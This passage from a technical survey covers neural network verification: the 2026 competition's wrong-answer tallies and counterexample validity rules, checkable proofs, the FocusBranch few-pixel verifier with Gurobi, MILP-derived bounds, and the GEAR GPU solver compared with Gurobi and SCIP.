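The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers. It consists of 100 random logical formulas translated into networks with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, which is the case for half of them. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

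### Checking counterexamples

When two verifiers disagree, *DelBugV* (2023) identifies the faulty one the same way the competition does, by running the network on the reported counterexample. It then looks for a smaller network that triggers the same error, which makes the bug easier to find.

The check is less clear-cut when the output is very close to the limit. Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the constraints by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the allowed inputs.

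Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed range. The organizers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof by another tool. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot refute a proof.

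Suppose the property is f > 0. An input with f = −0.001 refutes a claimed proof, but one with f = 0.00005 does not, and the tool that claimed the proof and the tool that submitted the input can both receive points. The rule avoids penalizing a tool for tiny differences between its own calculation and the organizers'. But the organizers' calculation also has rounding error, so the result for an input very close to the limit still depends on the software.

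### The wrong answers of 2026

Eight tools gave a total of 1,135 answers that the organizers counted as wrong, including violations reported without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Wrong or invalid answers | Benchmarks | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | bug that corrupted its counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | not stated |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 | not stated |
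| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | not stated |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shifts 7, ACAS Xu 3 | not stated |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | probably its sampling method |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | not stated |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | not stated |

Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, accounts for 84% of the total. A last-minute bug made it submit invalid inputs, so that figure doesn't measure the quality of its bounds. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimization, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are not sound.

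NeuralSAT's errors on safeNLP were probably invalid counterexamples too. The benchmark has 662 properties with a known counterexample. NeuralSAT supplied 573 valid ones and received 86 penalties, a total of 659. SuperSimple's plain attack found counterexamples for all 662, so NeuralSAT is unlikely to have mistakenly proved 86 of them. The stricter input check may have caused the penalties, although Ladner and colleagues do not say so.

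SuperSimple's 14 errors all came from SAT ReLU, where a counterexample must have inputs of exactly 0 or 1. This leaves no margin for rounding in the inputs an attack finds or in the bounds. The 2026 counts therefore reflect how tools report counterexamples much more than how often their proofs are false.

### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is to solve the MILP exactly. SCIP 10 (Hojny et al.) has a mode that uses fractions instead of rounded numbers. It can also write a certificate, a file that records the steps of the proof so that a separate program can check them without relying on SCIP. But exact arithmetic is much slower, so this is realistic only for small networks. Gurobi and CPLEX do not provide such certificates.

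A specialized verifier can also produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. In the two-neuron example, the proof would list the three final subproblems (s off, s on with d off, and both on) and the multipliers that give a bound of 0.5 for each. The checker would check that the three cases cover every possibility and recalculate each bound with fractions. It would not need to repeat the search or use the verifier's method for choosing splits.

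This works because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, even if they come from inaccurate 32-bit calculations. Rounding may make the multipliers slightly worse, but carefully recalculating the bound from them still gives a correct result. The checker could use ordinary floating-point numbers if it always rounded in the safe direction.

Proof size is an obstacle, since a search with 100,000 final subproblems on a network with 3,000 ReLUs could require up to 300 million slopes and multipliers. Cuts also need their own proofs. For a BICCOS cut, the proof could use the bound of the subproblem the cut came from, but CPLEX does not supply a derivation of its cuts that a checker could follow.

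Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. They cite three papers on how to produce such proofs, with developers of Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the authors.

Even a correct proof usually applies to a network computed in exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its calculations. If rounding changes f by at most δ, a verifier can account for this by proving f > δ instead of f > 0. This requires first establishing δ for the software and hardware that will run the network.

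Correctness is therefore not a good reason to prefer a commercial solver to a GPU verifier. The solver's arithmetic is more precise, but its users cannot inspect its code. Anyone can test and repair an open-source GPU verifier. No published test has compared a pure MILP verifier with a GPU verifier on the same problems with known answers, so nobody knows which gives more false proofs. An exact MILP solver is a good choice for someone who needs a checkable proof for a small network, but it lacks the speed that made Gurobi attractive.

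## General-purpose solvers today: where they win and where they lose

Some GPU verifiers still use a MILP solver for part of the work because it is faster. *FocusBranch* (November 2026) presents a GPU verifier of the same name that passes its last unsolved subproblems to Gurobi. The verifier's developers found that using α,β-CROWN for those subproblems instead was ten times slower on average.

### When only a few pixels may change

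The robustness properties in the earlier sections let every pixel change by a small amount. FocusBranch deals with attacks that change at most k pixels but can give them any value. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time.

FocusBranch first runs a CROWN-style backward pass, which gives a linear lower bound on the correct label's lead over a rival label. It then calculates how far each pixel alone could lower this linear function and subtracts the k largest reductions. If the result is positive for every rival, the image is robust.

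Suppose an image has four pixels, of which two may change. The linear function equals 8 at the original image, and the four pixels can lower it by 5, 4, 2 and 1. The worst pair gives 8 − 5 − 4 = −1, so FocusBranch has to branch. It creates one subproblem per pixel, in which that pixel counts as one of the two changes. The lowest value is 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 for the third pixel and 8 − 1 − 5 = 2 for the fourth, so no attack that changes either of them can succeed. Only the pair of the first two pixels remains. In practice, FocusBranch repeats the backward pass for every subproblem, and the tighter limits on what may change usually improve the bound.

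On a real image with k = 5, proving a single-pixel subproblem rules out more than 15 billion sets of pixels. FocusBranch can also branch on larger groups. For example, the triples {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} together contain all six pairs that can be formed from four pixels, so three checks can replace six. Before the search, FocusBranch samples subproblems of different kinds, records how often it can prove them and how long that takes, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

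The developers tested 13 networks with k between 3 and 6, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch proved robustness in 2,799 of 3,189 cases. For k = 5, it proved 641 of 740, while the best earlier tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, proved 375.

### The subproblems left for Gurobi

FocusBranch cannot branch further once it has fixed which k pixels change. If the bound is still negative, as for the first two pixels in the example, the remaining error comes from the ReLUs, which FocusBranch does not split. The remaining problem is an ordinary verification problem in which k pixels vary and the rest are constant, and FocusBranch passes it to Gurobi using Tjeng and colleagues' encoding.

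Only 206 of FocusBranch's 2,799 successful proofs (7.4%) needed Gurobi. But this count excludes runs that timed out, and the developers say FocusBranch relies heavily on MILP solving for the largest network (34,688 neurons) and for the only CIFAR-10 network.

The developers compared Gurobi with α,β-CROWN only on the smallest network, which has 384 neurons, and only for k = 3. In the main experiment, FocusBranch proved all 89 images in this setting in less than 0.1 seconds on average, and only three needed the kind of branching that can lead to Gurobi. The tenfold difference may therefore come from very few images.

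The developers did not test why α,β-CROWN was slower, but the small size of the subproblems is a plausible reason. With three free pixels, most neurons probably have narrow input ranges and few are unstable, so Gurobi may need little or no branching. α,β-CROWN still has to start up, and it usually runs an attack and optimizes its slopes. The search is also too small to use a GPU's parallelism fully. α,β-CROWN's settings could matter too, because splitting the input box may work better than splitting ReLUs when there are so few inputs. The paper does not say which method α,β-CROWN used.

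### The pixel limit as a side constraint

A MILP solver can also handle the limit on changed pixels directly. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and let $x_v^*$ be the original value of pixel v. A binary variable $w_v$ records whether the pixel may change:

$$x_v^*(1 - w_v) \;\le\; x_v \;\le\; x_v^* + (1 - x_v^*)\,w_v, \qquad \sum_v w_v \le k.$$

Both limits equal the pixel's original value if $w_v = 0$, and the pixel can take any value from 0 to 1 if $w_v = 1$. Adding these constraints to the big-M encoding gives a complete verifier without any new rules for bounding or branching.

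FocusBranch's developers ran a MILP of this kind in Gurobi. The table adds up the results for k from 3 to 6.

| Method | Proofs on fully connected networks (1,817 cases) | Proofs on convolutional networks (1,372 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 1,599 | 1,200 |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 1,235 | not compared here |
| Full MILP in Gurobi | 1,245 | 0 |

On the fully connected networks, Gurobi proved slightly more cases than a tool built for few-pixel attacks. It was not much slower than FocusBranch, averaging 58.7 seconds per proof to FocusBranch's 44.6, although FocusBranch's average includes cases that Gurobi failed to prove. Gurobi proved no cases on the convolutional networks, and size is a likely reason, since those networks have at least 3,604 neurons and the fully connected ones have at most 1,536.

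An unusual constraint can also expose mistakes in specialized code. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, has its own bounding rule for changes to a few pixels. FocusBranch's developers found that this rule reported some images as verified even though they had known adversarial examples. The underlying method is sound, but the code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some networks take rescaled inputs. The inequalities above also assume this range, so a user would have to adapt them for those networks.

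### Pre-activation bounds from MILPs

On small fully connected networks, a MILP solver can also help a GPU verifier before the search begins. For example, Wang and colleagues used MILPs to tighten some of β-CROWN's pre-activation bounds. The solver bounds each chosen neuron's input by maximizing and minimizing it over an exact encoding of the earlier layers instead of a relaxation.

Suppose the original two-neuron network had a third neuron with input $y_s + y_d - 2.5$. The triangle relaxation allows $y_s + y_d$ to reach 3, so the input's upper bound is 0.5 and the neuron appears unstable. With binary variables, the solver finds that the sum is at most 2, which lowers the bound to −0.5. The neuron is therefore always off, and the search never has to split it.

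The MILP for a neuron in an early layer is small because it leaves out later layers. Each neuron can need two MILPs, though, which is feasible for a few hundred neurons but hardly feasible for tens of thousands.

With these MILP bounds, β-CROWN proved 62.0% of the images robust on an MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, compared with 42.8% for PRIMA. This result reflects both the MILP bounds and the search. Attacks failed on 82.0% of the images, so 20% were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. On a larger convolutional MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 79.3% robust without MILP bounds, and attacks failed on 80.4%. A small, dense network can therefore be harder for a GPU verifier than a larger convolutional one. *SART*'s tests are consistent with this, as MIPVerify beat β-CROWN's default settings on five of six fully connected networks.

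α-CROWN+MIP divides the work the other way round, with bound propagation supplying the starting bounds and Gurobi doing the search.

### From verification to optimization

Some tasks need the minimum and the input that attains it, whereas verification needs only the minimum's sign. One example is finding the best input to a trained network, the task on which the 2026 pruning study compared Gurobi with HiGHS. A MILP solver is a natural choice for this task because its heuristics for finding good solutions are much more useful than in verification. If the input must also respect a budget or a physical limit, the user can add that as a constraint.

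*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) presents a solver that extends the methods of GPU verifiers to such tasks. It handles nonlinear programs, whose objective and constraints may contain products, exponentials or trigonometric functions. All variables must be continuous and have finite ranges, so it can't solve MILPs. Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team is one of its developers.

The paper uses a simple example to show why a verifier must be modified to do this. Suppose we minimize x over [0, 1] subject to x ≥ ½. The optimum is ½, but a lower bound that ignores the constraint is 0 on every box that contains 0, however small the box. Adding λ(½ − x) to the objective fixes this, because with λ = 1 the sum is ½ everywhere.

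GEAR does the same for nonlinear constraints. Write each one as $f_i(x) \le 0$ and call the objective $f_0$. A backward pass gives a linear lower bound $\underline{f}_i$ for each of these functions on a box B, and GEAR combines them:

$$\min_{x \in B}\Big[\,\underline{f}_0(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \underline{f}_i(x)\Big].$$

Any λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, as with β-CROWN's multipliers. GEAR can calculate the minimum for thousands of boxes at once without solving an LP, and it searches for good multipliers with gradient steps and PDHG. The same linear functions let it discard boxes where the constraints cannot all hold, shrink other boxes by clipping, and choose which variable to split. It runs many local searches in parallel to find good solutions.

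The bound is looser than an LP's. For instance, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. An LP can use both lower bounds together, while the backward pass uses only one, just as it uses a single line below each unstable ReLU.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also measured how much each part of GEAR contributes, on 505 problems from two public collections:

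| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation with a verifier's usual attack | 0 |
| + presolve and methods that run on the CPU | 219 |
| + parallel search for good solutions | 269 |
| + bounds that use the constraints, and clipping | 366 |
| + tighter relaxations | 410 |
| + its own branching rule | 421 |

GEAR's first version solved nothing because the attack ignores the constraints and does not keep any solutions it finds. The final version is still partly a conventional solver, since for some problems it runs branch-and-bound on the CPU, using dual simplex with warm starts, and then passes the open subproblems to the GPU.

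### Easy and hard instances

The general-purpose solvers ran on the same eight-core processor as GEAR, but only GEAR used the machine's GPU, an Nvidia RTX 5090. All had 180 seconds per problem. A problem counted as solved if the solver found a feasible solution and proved it was within 0.01% of the optimum.

| Problems | Number | GEAR | Gurobi | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 505 | 421 | 401 | 364 |
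| GAMS World collection | 265 | 251 | 227 | 209 |
| MINLPLib collection | 240 | 170 | 174 | 155 |
| Up to 20 variables | 334 | 327 | 304 | 289 |
| 21 to 100 variables | 80 | 66 | 66 | 58 |
| More than 100 variables | 91 | 28 | 31 | 17 |
| Up to 20 constraints | 330 | 322 | 298 | 278 |
| More than 20 constraints | 175 | 99 | 103 | 86 |

GEAR's lead comes from problems with few variables and few constraints. In neural network verification, by contrast, MILP solvers have done best on small problems. GEAR did especially well on functions that are hard to relax, solving 131 of the 147 problems with exponentials, logarithms, roots or trigonometric functions, while Gurobi solved 110.

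Gurobi was far quicker on easy problems. For problems that both GEAR and at least one of six general-purpose solvers solved, the fastest of the six took a median of 0.03 to 0.06 seconds, depending on problem size. GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds and was faster on only eight of 405 problems. Picking the fastest of six solvers for each problem exaggerates the difference, but GEAR needs a few seconds just to prepare the problem and start the GPU, which is longer than these medians. GEAR overtook Gurobi in the number of problems solved only after 35 seconds, so Gurobi would have come first with a 30-second limit.

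The GPU search explains only part of GEAR's success on the harder problems. GEAR finished 293 of its 421 problems before any branching on the GPU. For the other 128, the GPU search examined a median of 318 boxes, and only five problems needed 100,000 or more.

GEAR solved 22 problems that neither Gurobi nor SCIP did. On six of them, another solver's answer failed because it violated a constraint by more than 10⁻⁶, usually only slightly. Another nine of the 22 depended on special proofs for two families of problems. For one family, GEAR replaces the variables with their logarithms, which makes the problem convex and removes the need to branch. A CPU solver could do the same.

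On the 18 problems that Gurobi or SCIP solved and GEAR did not, the general-purpose solvers more clearly won because of their search. Sixteen of these problems involve water networks, circle packing, or pooling (mixing liquids in shared tanks so that each product meets its quality limits). They have many constraints that multiply two variables, such as a flow and a concentration. GEAR's and Gurobi's LP relaxations gave nearly the same starting bounds on these 16 problems, but Gurobi then processed between 2,900 and 40,000 nodes per second, while GEAR's CPU search processed a median of 27. Passing the remaining subproblems to the GPU hardly helped because its bounds were weaker than the LP's. The GPU closed a median of 0.74% of the remaining gap on the 14 problems that reached this stage.

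On OVAL Base, by contrast, β-CROWN processed branches thousands of times faster than the LP-based BaBSR. The LPs in the water and pooling models are presumably much smaller and sparser than those of a convolutional network, so Gurobi can reoptimize them very quickly after each split and has both the tighter bound and the higher speed.

### Size, structure and time limits

A general-purpose solver therefore seems most competitive when its LPs solve quickly or when cuts and presolve leave little to search. Small, dense networks and subproblems with only a few free inputs can meet these conditions. A short time limit also favors the general-purpose solver, because a GPU tool may spend several seconds on preparation. A GPU verifier has the advantage when a single LP takes seconds and the verifier's bounds are tight enough for additional splits to help. Side constraints make a general-purpose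 solver more convenient, but not always faster, as Gurobi's failure on the convolutional networks shows.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. FocusBranch compares Gurobi and α,β-CROWN directly on one network, with one value of k. GEAR's problems are not neural networks, and its developers left out models that needed too much GPU memory, which probably removed some of the largest. The effects of size and structure are hard to separate because FocusBranch's fully connected networks are all smaller than its convolutional ones. Running both tools on the same few-pixel subproblems while increasing k and network size one at a time would show where α,β-CROWN starts to outperform Gurobi.
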